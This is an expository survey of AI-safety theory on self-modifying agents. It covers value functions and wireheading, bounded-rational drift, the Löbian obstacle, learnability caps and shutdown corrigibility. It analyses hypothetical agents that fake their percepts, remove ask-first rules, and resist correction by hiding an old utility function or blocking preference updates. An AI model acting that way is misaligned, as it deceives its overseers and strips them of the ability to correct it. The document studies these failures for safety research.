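The best policy, $\pi^*$, picks the pair with the highest expected utility, with later utility counting for less. Hibbard proved that $\pi^*$ always picks itself as its successor. Switching to another policy could be strictly better only if, after some observation, that policy picked a more valuable pair than $\pi^*$ would. This is impossible because $\pi^*$ has all the same options and picks the most valuable one.

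However, a change that gains the agent nothing may also lose it nothing, so the agent might make the change arbitrarily. Hibbard rules this out by assuming that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. The proof also assumes that the environment cannot read or alter the agent's program.

### Three ways to judge a change

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, did without Hibbard's rule about ties and asked which features of an agent make it keep its goal. In their model, the agent's action at step $t$ has two parts:

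$$a_t = (\check{a}_t, \, u_{t+1})$$

Here $\check{a}_t$ is what the agent does in the world, such as a chess move, and $u_{t+1}$ is the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent keeps its goal by choosing $u_{t+1} = u_t$. After each action it receives a percept $e_t$, which is everything it observes in response. In a second version of the model, the action picks the next policy, $\pi_{t+1}$, instead of the next utility function. Both versions exaggerate the agent's power by letting it make any modification at any step. Everitt and colleagues did this on purpose, because an agent that keeps its goal when it can make any modification should also keep it when it has fewer options.

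A utility function scores the history so far between 0 and 1, and each step into the future reduces the weight of a score by a factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. The highest possible total is therefore $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. To compare actions, the agent estimates the total that each would lead to, and the formula for this estimate is its value function. The paper compares three of them:

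$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} \, u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big] \\
Q^{\text{ignorant}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} \, u_{t}(h_k)\Big] \\
Q^{\text{realistic}} &= \mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t} \, u_{t}(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}
$$

where $h_k$ is the history of world actions and percepts up to step $k$, with the modifications left out. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, $u_{k+1}$. The ignorant and realistic agents use the one they have now, $u_t$. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ stands for an average over futures in which the present policy goes on choosing every action, as if modifications made no difference to later choices. In $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$, each new version of the agent makes its own choices.

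The same mistakes are possible in the file assistant's loop. The loop would be hedonistic if it let a candidate rewrite the tests and then graded it on the rewritten tests. It would be ignorant if it kept the tests fixed but ignored the edits a candidate would later make. A realistic loop would keep the present tests and use them to judge the candidate together with all its later edits.

### The chess agent

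To compare the value functions, Everitt and colleagues imagine a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a program. The program returns the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent's initial utility function is the reward. The designer wants the agent to look for good moves, but the agent discovers that a bug in the program lets it type a command that changes its utility function to "return 1", which gives every situation the highest score.

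An example with invented numbers makes the results easier to compare. Each step is a whole game, worth 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The agent wins 60% of its games when it tries to win and 5% when it doesn't care. In the model, the command is an extra part of an action, so typing it doesn't affect the game in progress.

| Value function | Estimated value of keeping the goal | Estimated value of "return 1" | What the agent does |
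|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | May or may not type it |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.05 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent sees a score of 1 in every future game, which adds up to 10. This is an instance of the paper's Theorem 14. Let $u'$ be the utility function that always returns 1, and let $\pi'$ be a policy that always selects $u'$. Then for every policy $\pi$ and every history $h$,

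$$V^{\text{hedonistic}, \pi}(h) \le V^{\text{hedonistic}, \pi'}(h) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

where $V$ is the value of following a policy after a history. The theorem holds because no utility function can return more than 1 and $u'$ returns 1 at every step. Having made the change, the agent can play any moves it likes. In the worst case it would care only about surviving to enjoy its perfect score, and people might find it hard to stop. It might also not mind if they shut it down.

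The ignorant agent expects 6 either way, because it assumes that it will go on playing as it does now. Theorem 15 generalises this. If the policies $\pi$ and $\tilde{\pi}$ differ only in the modification they make after $h$, then

$$V^{\text{ignorant}, \tilde{\pi}}(h) = V^{\text{ignorant}, \pi}(h)$$

The ignorant agent scores outcomes with its present utility function, predicts its future moves from its present policy, and assumes that its percepts will be the same whatever it does to itself. It therefore expects the same utility whether or not it modifies itself, so it is indifferent and might type the command or damage its own circuits by accident. If it did type the command, it would collect 1.05 by its original utility function while still expecting 6.

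The realistic agent foresees this loss. It expects 0.6 from the current game and 0.45 from all later games, because its successor won't try to win them. According to Theorem 16, if the first policy $\pi_1$ is the best one by the realistic value function, then at every later step $t$, and whatever the agent has observed,

$$Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h, \pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1^{\text{realistic}}\big(h, \pi_1(h)\big)$$

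The subscript on $Q_1$ means that it measures value using the original utility function. By that measure, each later version of the agent acts as well as the first version would have in its place.

The proof is by induction over versions. Suppose version $t$ acts optimally and is considering a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so even one such lapse makes this successor worth less than $\pi_1$. Version $t$ would therefore not choose it, so version $t+1$ is also optimal. The same argument applies to every later version.

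The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as faster code that picks equally good moves. Hibbard's proposition shows only that some optimal agent doesn't modify itself, while Theorem 16 covers every optimal realistic agent, however it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's proposition is also true of ignorant agents, so it can't rule out that they modify themselves by accident. They also concede that realistic agents perform well almost by definition, since the realistic value function is the expected utility by the original standard. The theorem adds that no later version of the agent departs from that standard.

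### What the theorem assumes

Theorem 16 is about a perfect optimiser. The first policy must be the best possible, and each version must detect every lapse in a proposed successor, even one that would occur only in very unlikely situations. Bounded agents, which can make mistakes, need a separate analysis.

The agent must also know what each change will do. In the model it always does, because the action specifies the next policy or utility function. An agent that edits a script or runs a round of training isn't given this information. Everitt and colleagues consider relaxing this assumption an important next step. The problem also arises when an agent revises how it learns. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) points out that a seemingly rational change of this kind can leave the agent with more possible predictors than it can distinguish between using its data. The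 agent might then keep its objective but lose its ability to learn.

Not all real learning algorithms calculate the realistic value. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a later treatment of the theory, cites analyses suggesting that some variants of the SARSA algorithm may calculate it naturally. SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best action at every later step, may be closer to the ignorant value function.

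Another assumption is that neither the agent's utility nor its predictions about the world depend on how it modifies itself. An agent that got utility from rewriting itself would obviously do so. The 2019 paper identifies less obvious failures. If others can see the agent's utility function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate, much as Omohundro's agent makes itself value revenge to deter attackers. And if people react to changes in the function, the agent may change it just to learn from their reaction.

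The guarantee also requires that the agent's own versions have chosen all the actions, though it holds for any sequence of percepts. A later version of the chess agent might play terribly in positions that its own moves would never lead to. This does no harm as long as the agent chooses every move, but the theorem doesn't cover what happens after a fault or an operator makes a move for it.

Finally, Everitt and colleagues measure performance by the first utility function, $u_1$, and assume that it captures what people want. If the designer of the file assistant forgot to include the user's wish to be asked, an ideal realistic agent would preserve that omission as reliably as everything else in the function, and would resist people who tried to correct it.

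### Keeping the goal and faking the evidence

A realistic chess agent won't set its utility to "return 1", but it might still hack the chess program to report a win after every game. This would leave its utility function, which is the reward it receives, unchanged. Everitt and colleagues note that Theorem 16 does not rule this out, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function and not to the percepts that go into it. Omohundro describes the same weakness in a chess robot that tries to maximize its internal count of wins, which it can increase without playing. Omohundro's remedy is to define utility by what should happen in the world.

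Hibbard worked out a version of that remedy. The agent learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and its utility function applies to the state of the world in that model. Hibbard tested the idea on a "delusion box", a device Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau proposed that lets an agent replace its own observations with any others it chooses. In one example, the agent can observe an on-off switch and scores a point whenever its action matches the switch's value at the next step. By watching the switch, it can predict three values out of four and has to guess the fourth, so it scores 0.875 on average. With the delusion box on, it can't see the switch and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

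Hibbard shows this in two small examples but doesn't prove it for agents in general. The incentive also disappears in a fully predictable world, because an agent that already has a perfect model no longer needs to observe. Still, the examples matter for how a builder words a preference. If the file assistant's utility function counts complaints about deleted files, it can score well by filtering its inbox. Filtering won't help if the function instead counts files deleted without consent, according to the assistant's best model of what happened.

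### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality does not require an agent to keep its goal. Their argument concerns means-rationality, which requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal will fail to achieve it, but only after the goal is no longer its own, so it never neglects a goal it still has. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals.

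In an online discussion of the paper, a critic responded with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and Marian knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic argues that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall but doesn't do something necessary to get one. Southan and colleagues hold that means-rationality has an exception for cases where the necessary means is keeping the goal itself.

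The dispute is about what it takes to have a goal. If having a goal includes judging the future by it, as the realistic value function does, then Marian makes a mistake on the first day; otherwise, she may be blameless. Theorem 16 can't settle this, because it assumes an agent that already judges the future by its present utility function. The hedonistic and ignorant agents are also perfect optimisers, but neither can be relied on to keep its goal. A builder who wants an agent to keep its goal therefore has to design for that, and can't expect it to follow from intelligence alone.

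### Putting the constraint inside the utility function

Suppose the file assistant is an ideal realistic agent whose utility function is the penalised score $s - \lambda v$, with $\lambda = 3$. Edit A is then worth 0.70, and edit B, which completes more tasks but sometimes deletes files unasked, is worth 0.65. If the assistant removed the penalty from its utility function, its successor would adopt edit B and value it at 0.80. But the assistant judges that change by its present utility function, under which the outcome is worth only 0.65. It therefore keeps the penalty, even though it has no rule against removing it. Everitt and colleagues note that not needing such a rule is a practical advantage, because a utility function that penalised all self-modification would also block useful changes such as faster code, and it could be hard to write one that allowed only those.

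The assistant preserves the trade-off, but that may not be enough to preserve the behaviour. With $\lambda = 1$, edit B is worth 0.75, and the assistant adopts it while leaving the penalty unchanged. A builder also cannot write an absolute ban into a utility function of this kind. Utility is bounded, so a violation can lower it by only a limited amount, and for any given gain the assistant will accept a small enough chance of a violation.

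The builder could instead leave the ban out of the utility function and impose it as a separate rule, but then Theorem 16 gives the agent no reason to keep it. Everitt and colleagues describe a similar case. Designers often make an agent occasionally try unpromising actions to learn more about its environment. If this lowers expected utility, a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Similarly, an assistant whose utility function counts only tidied folders would remove a rule to ask first if asking meant it tidied fewer folders. Omohundro doubts that stronger barriers would work either, because even an agent with a built-in revulsion against changing its own code could build a second agent to do what it can't do itself.

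## Does the objective still hold when the agent makes mistakes?

The proof that an ideal agent keeps its objective assumes that every version of the agent chooses perfectly, which no working agent does. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) let the agent in Everitt and colleagues' model make small mistakes. They found that the harm from mistaken knowledge does not grow over time, but the harm from mistaken choices can grow until the agent achieves none of what it was built to do.

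### Four imperfect agents

As before, each step is worth at most 1, and the agent discounts later steps by a factor $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted total is at most 100.

An $\epsilon$-optimiser chooses actions that are almost the best. If $Q(h, a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ after history $h$, its policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$Q(h, \pi(h)) \ge \max_a Q(h, a) - \epsilon$$

The other three agents choose perfectly but have faulty knowledge. A misaligned agent's utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ at each step. An ignorant agent is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ about the probability of what it will observe next. An impatient agent uses a discount factor $\gamma$ smaller than the correct one, $\gamma^*$. The table shows the most each can lose from step $t$ onwards, with an example for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

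| Agent | Largest loss from step $t$ on | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\epsilon$-optimiser | $\min\big(\epsilon / \gamma^{t-1}, \; 1/(1-\gamma)\big)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 100 from step 918 |
| Misaligned | $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ | 2 |
| Ignorant | $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))$ | 99.5 |
| Impatient | about $(2\gamma^{*k} - 1)/(1-\gamma^*)$, where $\gamma^k = 1/2$ | 867 out of 1,000, if $\gamma^* = 0.999$ |

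Tětek and colleagues show that these bounds are tight to within a constant factor, so in some environments an agent can do about as badly as the bounds allow.

Only the bound for the $\epsilon$-optimiser grows with $t$. It starts at 0.01, reaches about 1.5 at step 501, and hits the maximum of 100 at step 918. It grows because a loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ is discounted to $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at step 1. The first version is an $\epsilon$-optimiser as long as this discounted loss is at most $\epsilon$, so the loss at step $t$ can be as large as $\epsilon / \gamma^{t-1}$.

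For instance, an agent that can earn 1 or 0 at each step might turn itself into a version that will earn 1 for 917 steps and 0 forever after. Measured from step 1, the loss is $100 \times 0.99^{917}$, or just under 0.01, which is within the agent's margin of error. If the agent couldn't modify itself, and its choices stayed within 0.01 of the best in every situation, its loss measured from step 918 would also be at most 0.01.

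Better accuracy delays the collapse surprisingly little. If $\epsilon$ is a hundred times smaller, the bound reaches 100 at step 1,376 instead of 918. Steeper discounting makes the collapse come sooner. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the maximum is only 10, and the bound reaches it at step 67.

People who discount the future exactly as the agent does have no reason to mind the loss, which is worth only 0.01 to them in total. Tětek and colleagues are concerned with designers who care about the distant future but make the agent discount it, only because planning so far ahead takes too much computation. The loop around the file assistant discounts the future even more steeply, giving no weight to how an edit will affect later ones.

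Errors of knowledge don't compound, because a perfect chooser uses its present beliefs and utility function to judge every successor and never picks one that does worse by them. The error stays within its original limit, but the loss it causes can be large from the first step. For example, the impatient agent might have to choose between 69 good steps followed by nothing, and 69 steps of nothing followed by good steps forever. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it narrowly prefers the first option. At the correct discount factor of 0.999, the second is worth about 867 more.

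If the utility function gets a human preference slightly wrong, an agent that chooses perfectly will preserve the error. Even if the utility function captures the preference exactly, an agent can still lose it by being slightly careless about its successors.

This is the worst case, in which the agent can still make any modification and nobody ever corrects it. Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would perform this badly, and they expect a different analysis to apply when errors are random and usually negligible. The bound is also on the average loss across what the agent might observe. If one observation in 10,000 leads the agent to adopt a useless successor, the average loss is still under 0.01, even though the agent loses nearly everything in that case.

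They read the result partly as an argument for more research on corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it. If someone can make sure that the version running at step 500 is again within 0.01 of the best choice, the agent can lose at most 0.01 from there, whatever earlier versions did. The agent can't be relied on to correct itself, because its reasoning about its own mistakes is open to the same mistakes.

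### Why an agent cannot prove its successor safe

An agent could try to avoid bad choices by making only changes it can prove safe, as the Gödel machine does. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) studied agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, including in their goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most straightforward design runs into a logical problem they named the Löbian obstacle.

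Imagine that the file assistant reasons in a proof system $T$. It runs a script only after proving in $T$ that the script is safe, meaning that it never deletes a file unasked. It now wants to hand over to a faster version that follows the same rule and uses the same system. Write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". By reading the new version's code, the assistant can establish that for every script $a$,

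$$\text{new version runs } a \;\rightarrow\; \Box\,\text{Safe}(a)$$

But it needs to know that

$$\text{new version runs } a \;\rightarrow\; \text{Safe}(a)$$

The missing step is $\Box\,\text{Safe}(a) \rightarrow \text{Safe}(a)$, meaning that if $T$ proves a script is safe, then it is safe. Anyone who relies on $T$ already believes this. But $T$ can't prove it for every script, because Martin Löb published a proof in 1955 that if $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. An assistant that had the missing step for every script could therefore prove every script safe, including one that wipes the disk.

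The proof of the theorem uses a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$. Gödel's methods guarantee that such a sentence exists.

1. By the definition of $L$, $T$ proves $L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow \varphi)$.
2. Whatever $T$ proves, it can also prove to be provable. So it proves $\Box(L \rightarrow (\Box L \rightarrow \varphi))$.
3. If an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion. Applying this twice gives $\Box L \rightarrow (\Box\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi)$.
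4. $T$ also proves $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\Box L$, which together with step 3 gives $\Box L \rightarrow \Box\varphi$.
5. Now assume that $T$ proves $\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$. With step 4, this gives $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$.
6. But $\Box L \rightarrow \varphi$ is equivalent to $L$, so $T$ has proved $L$. It therefore also proves $\Box L$.
7. Steps 5 and 6 together give $\varphi$.

The assistant can still accept any particular proof it has checked. To hand over to a successor, though, it must accept proofs that the successor hasn't found yet. The assistant could avoid this by predicting everything its successor will do, but then the successor would hardly be more capable. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, is about this situation, where an agent has to reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

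The problem also arises outside mathematical proof. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once an agent can reason about sentences that refer to themselves. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

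### Partial solutions

One way around the obstacle is to give the assistant a stronger system than its successor has, by adding an axiom that whatever $T$ proves is true. The assistant can then trust a successor that uses plain $T$. But each generation has to be weaker than the one before, so later versions can prove less, and a lineage that starts with a hundred such axioms can hand over to a successor only a hundred times.

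Another technique, parametric polymorphism, adds a number $k$ to the system without specifying its value. A new axiom lets the agent trust a proof about $k$ if $k$ is above zero, but the conclusion then holds only for $k - 1$. For example, if the successor proves that an action is safe for $k$ steps, its predecessor can conclude that the action is safe for $k - 1$ steps. People outside the system can see that $k may be as large as they like, so the agent is safe for any finite number of steps. The agent can't prove that $k$ is above zero, and it isn't clear what $k$ would mean to it.

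Too much trust causes a different failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent's goal is that somebody eventually presses a button. If it trusts its successor to make sure this happens, it can leave the button alone. If every later version reasons the same way, nobody ever presses it. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* reports that parametric polymorphism solves both this problem and the Löbian one. The paper also lists open questions, including how an agent that is itself part of the world could justify trusting its own reasoning.

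Other results get further by adding assumptions or restrictions. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, show that under certain assumptions about the outside world, an agent that requires a safety proof can justify changes that leave most of its design intact. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) replaces truth with the weaker notion of assertibility, and also suggests restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, implement the principle "if $\varphi$ is provable, then $\varphi$" in HOL4, a working theorem prover. They had to assume that a large cardinal exists, which is an infinite set too big for the usual axioms of mathematics to prove there is one.

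An agent that reasons with probabilities may avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but this didn't show that such an agent would keep its properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches the first results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These agents follow updateless decision theory, so they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation they would face. The main theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to the best action that leaves it unchanged, because a modification can only force some later action, and the agent expects to choose the best one anyway.

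The theorem needs strong assumptions. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot trigger further modifications. The agent must also know how good its best future action will be, or overestimate it, before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Even under these assumptions, the theorem shows only that the agent doesn't prefer to modify itself, so it might still do so when modifying and not modifying are equally good.

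The Löbian obstacle probably doesn't matter much for the agents people are building now, since their loops rely on tests instead of proofs. It also applies only to what a system can prove about itself. A checker outside the agent can examine each proof as it arrives, so it doesn't need to rely on proofs it hasn't seen. The obstacle does rule out the simplest version of a self-contained guarantee, in which the agent certifies its successors and they certify theirs, all in one proof system.

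### When an agent outgrows its evidence

Tětek and colleagues' model assumes a fixed limit on an agent's errors of knowledge. Real agents keep learning, and a change to how they learn can add new errors. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* works out when an agent that changes how it learns can still learn from examples. This depends on the capacity of the agent's predictors, meaning how many different patterns they can fit.

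Suppose the file assistant predicts from a file's age whether the user would object to deleting it. It scales the age to a number $x$ between −1 and 1, calculates a polynomial in $x$, and predicts an objection if the result is positive. A polynomial of degree 0 is a constant, so the prediction is the same for every file. With degree 1, the prediction can switch once as age increases, for example from "objects" for recent files to "doesn't object" for old ones. With degree $d$, it can switch up to $d$ times.

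The paper measures capacity by the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$, it is $d + 1$. With a polynomial of degree 19, the assistant can match any set of answers about twenty files of different ages, even random ones. Fitting the user's real answers perfectly would therefore give it no evidence about the twenty-first file.

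If the assistant can raise the degree whenever this improves its score, each increase can look like progress, because a higher degree never has to fit the examples worse. The reachable family is the set of all predictors the agent could reach by following its self-modification rule. Each degree has finite capacity, but the reachable family has infinite capacity if there is no highest degree.

The main theorem is that learning is guaranteed if and only if there is a finite number $K$ such that

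$$\text{VC}(\text{reachable family}) \le K$$

"Guaranteed" means that for any accuracy and confidence you choose, some number of examples is enough to get that close to the best predictor in the family, with that confidence. The same number works for any source, as long as the examples are drawn independently from a single source that doesn't change.

If the capacity is at most $K$, the error rate measured on $n$ examples will, with probability $1 - \delta$, be close to the true error rate for every predictor in the family at once. The difference is at most about

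$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

so whichever predictor the agent ends up with, its results are a fair guide once $n$ is much larger than $K$. If the capacity is infinite, then for any $n$ there are, say, $100n$ points that the family can label in every possible way. A learner that has seen $n$ of them can only guess the rest, so no number of examples is enough for every case.

The theorem doesn't show that agents will grow without limit. An assistant whose only objective is to fit twenty examples gains nothing by going beyond degree 19. The paper's proof that growth continues assumes a utility function that also rewards capacity itself. Learning can also succeed without the guarantee. According to the paper, large neural networks often learn far better than such worst-case bounds would predict, but an agent free to keep enlarging itself can't count on this.

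### A margin and a cap

The paper's remedy is the Two-Gate rule. It accepts a change only if the new predictor does clearly better on a separate validation set, and only if it belongs to a family, fixed in advance, with capacity of at most $K$. The margin for "clearly better" is

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{old}} - (2\epsilon_V + \tau)$$

where $\epsilon_V$ is the most by which a measured error rate is likely to differ from the true one, and $\tau$ is the real improvement the builder insists on. With $\epsilon_V = 0.02$ and $\tau = 0.01$, a new version has to cut the measured error by five percentage points, say from 20% to 15%. Even if the old version's true error was 18% and the new one's is 17%, the agent has improved by a point. This also limits the number of changes. An agent that starts with 30% error, when the best possible is 10%, can pass the gates at most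 twenty times.

The rule needs a lot of data. The formula for $\epsilon_V$ contains a constant that the paper doesn't specify. If it is 1, then with $K = 10$, 95% confidence and the fifty sample folders used by the file assistant's loop, $\epsilon_V$ is about 0.51. A change would then have to cut the error rate by more than 100 percentage points, so the rule would reject every change. Getting $\epsilon_V$ down to 0.02 would take about 32,500 validation examples. The loop could reuse them for many changes, provided the builder fixed the family, the cap and the margin before looking at the results.

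It's also unclear how to apply the cap to a real agent, because nobody has a reliable way to calculate the capacity of a language model together with its memory, its tools and the code it may write. The paper treats this as an open problem. The agent must also be unable to change the gates, or it might loosen them. The guarantee covers only errors that the tests count, so an assistant that no longer asks before deleting files could still pass both gates.

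### Can an agent evolve beyond correction?

In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, the same three researchers (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argue more broadly that a self-modifying agent is safe only if it behaves acceptably now and remains teachable, meaning that people's corrections still change its general behaviour. An agent could keep passing its behavioural tests while losing this ability.

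Part of the argument follows from the learnability theorem. People can supply only a limited number of corrections. If the agent's capacity grows far beyond that number, it can fit each correction as a special case and leave the rest of its behavior unchanged. For example, if the assistant is told not to delete twenty particular photos without asking, it might learn to ask only about those twenty. The theorem shows only that no fixed number of corrections can be guaranteed to prevent this, not that it will happen.

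Wang and colleagues also warn that an agent might discard the concepts it needs to understand a correction, such as consent or harm. This warning doesn't follow from the theorem, because discarding concepts would usually reduce the agent's capacity, and the theorem allows small capacities. An agent whose only possible predictor is "the user never minds" has zero capacity, and no correction will ever change it. It still counts as perfectly learnable, because the theorem compares it with the best predictor in its own family, which is the one it already has.

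They also describe an agent that gives less and less weight to corrections as it updates itself. The theorem's positive half assumes a learner that picks the predictor with the fewest errors on its examples, so it doesn't cover an agent that ignores corrections. Bounded capacity may be necessary for teachability in the worst case, but it clearly isn't sufficient.

Corrections also rarely meet the assumption that data are independent draws from an unchanging source. People correct the mistakes they notice, the agent's behaviour affects which mistakes they can notice, and people change their minds. According to the earlier paper, its guarantees would need different mathematics in these conditions. So even an agent that stays under its capacity cap is not proven to learn from the corrections people actually give.

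The experimental evidence is slight. As a toy illustration, Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a small classifier on artificial data, one for a fixed amount of training and the other well beyond it, then gave both the same corrections. The corrections raised accuracy on new cases by 0.50 percentage points for the first version and 0.44 for the second. The spread was more than 0.3 points for both, so the difference could easily be noise. The set of possible predictors also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment didn't test growing capacity. Earlier research that they cite provides better support, showing that neural networks can lose the ability to learn new things after long training, even when they don't modify themselves.

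The idea does lead to a useful test, in which a builder gives the agent a fixed batch of corrections and checks whether its behaviour also changes in related cases. If corrections about twenty photos teach the assistant to ask about spreadsheets too, they have generalised. The builder could run this test on every new version, whether or not the theorem applies to it.

### What nobody has a framework for

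How well an agent can be taught also depends on the people teaching it. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that people lack clear frameworks for thinking about how recursive self-improvement is likely to turn out. At an October 2026 event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which going ahead would make sense. The suggestions ranged from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to making sure that the AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer plausibly explains this range by saying that the participants were imagining very different outcomes, but one group's discussion is only anecdotal evidence.

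Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that still works mostly inside computers. Others imagined one that runs factories and robots but reasons in terms people can understand. In the most extreme scenario, the AI thinks in concepts that people don't have, so human feedback would be of little use even if the AI wanted it and could learn from it perfectly. Conitzer compares this to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

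Some researchers hope to have AI systems do alignment research. Conitzer thinks this is better than nothing, but points out that building the system that takes over the research would be the last alignment work people did. They would have to get it right without a good understanding of what might go wrong.

A game between two developers shows why this uncertainty matters for the decision to start. Each chooses whether to begin recursive self-improvement. Beginning is worth 1 to the developer who does it and causes an expected damage of $r$ to both, and the damages are assumed to add up if both begin. If $r$ is below 1/2, both are better off when both begin than when neither does. If $r$ is between 1/2 and 1, they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each gains by beginning but both would be better off if neither did. If $r$ is above 1, each developer loses by beginning, whatever the other does.

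The last result changes if a second attempt adds no risk, for example because self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does. A developer who expects the other to begin then has nothing to lose by beginning too, so both may begin even though both would prefer that neither did. The right choice therefore depends on the size of $r$ and on whether a second attempt adds risk. Conitzer thinks people don't yet understand the risks, and that until they do, nobody can claim that recursive self-improvement is safe.

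## What if the preserved objective is wrong, or people change their minds?

An agent that keeps its objective through every rewrite also keeps any mistakes in that objective. When people discover a mistake, or come to want something different, they have to change an objective that the agent has reason to protect. A builder could make the objective easy to change, but then an accident or an attacker could also change a good one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists reliability and corrigibility as separate problems. An agent is reliable if it keeps pursuing the goals its designers gave it, and corrigible if it cooperates when they try to fix a mistake in its design. Reliability alone is not enough because designers don't always specify the right goals.

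### A gap in the objective

An objective is misspecified when it rewards something its designers didn't want. Suppose the file assistant's utility function counts the gigabytes of duplicate files the assistant removes. The designer was thinking of accidental copies, but some people copy their photos to a second disk as a backup. The assistant removes 100 gigabytes a month, and 40 of those are backups.

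A user notices and asks for a corrected utility function that leaves backups alone. An ideal realistic agent, which judges every future by its current utility function, expects its corrected successor to clear only 60 gigabytes a month. It therefore counts the correction as a loss of 40 gigabytes for every month the successor runs. It will prevent the correction if doing so loses less than that, perhaps by hiding a spare copy of the old function. The assistant may understand that the designer made a mistake, but this doesn't change its choice, because its utility depends only on the gigabytes cleared.

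Learning from feedback doesn't automatically help. Suppose the utility function is a preference model that the builder updates every month from users' ratings. The current model gives a high score to deleting backups, and the assistant can predict that the next update will lower that score. If the assistant judges future outcomes by the current model, it does best to block the update and stop learning. If its utility is "whatever the user actually wants", it benefits from the update, because the preference model is only its best guess about a goal that stays the same. The builder has to decide which part of the agent is the goal and which part is a belief about the goal.

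Even an agent that sincerely serves others can have a gap of this kind. Conitzer, in *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, imagines humans who are aligned with ants. They rush to kill an anteater, risking their own lives. When the ants later start dying in large numbers for no obvious reason, the humans don't know what to do, or whether to respond at all, and carry on with their tasks.

### Making the agent indifferent

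Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the notion of corrigibility and studied the simplest correction, a button that shuts the agent down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, paraphrases their criteria roughly as follows:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
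3. It doesn't press the button itself or cause others to press it.
4. Any agents it creates also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

Thornley, a philosopher who sees the shutdown problem as mainly an engineering problem, states it in three conditions that omit the fourth criterion. That criterion may matter most for a self-evolving agent, because each new version is an agent that the previous one helped create.

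The best-known attempt to meet the criteria is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010. The agent has a normal utility function, $U_X$, and a second one, $U_Y$, that rewards a clean shutdown. A press of the button switches it from one to the other. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, the agent should want to keep this switch even when it can modify itself, and should want neither to prevent a press nor to cause one. To achieve this, the builder pays the agent compensation for being shut down:

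$$
U = \begin{cases} U_X & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_Y + \theta & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}
$$

$$
\theta = \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_X \,|\, a] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[U_Y \,|\, a]
$$

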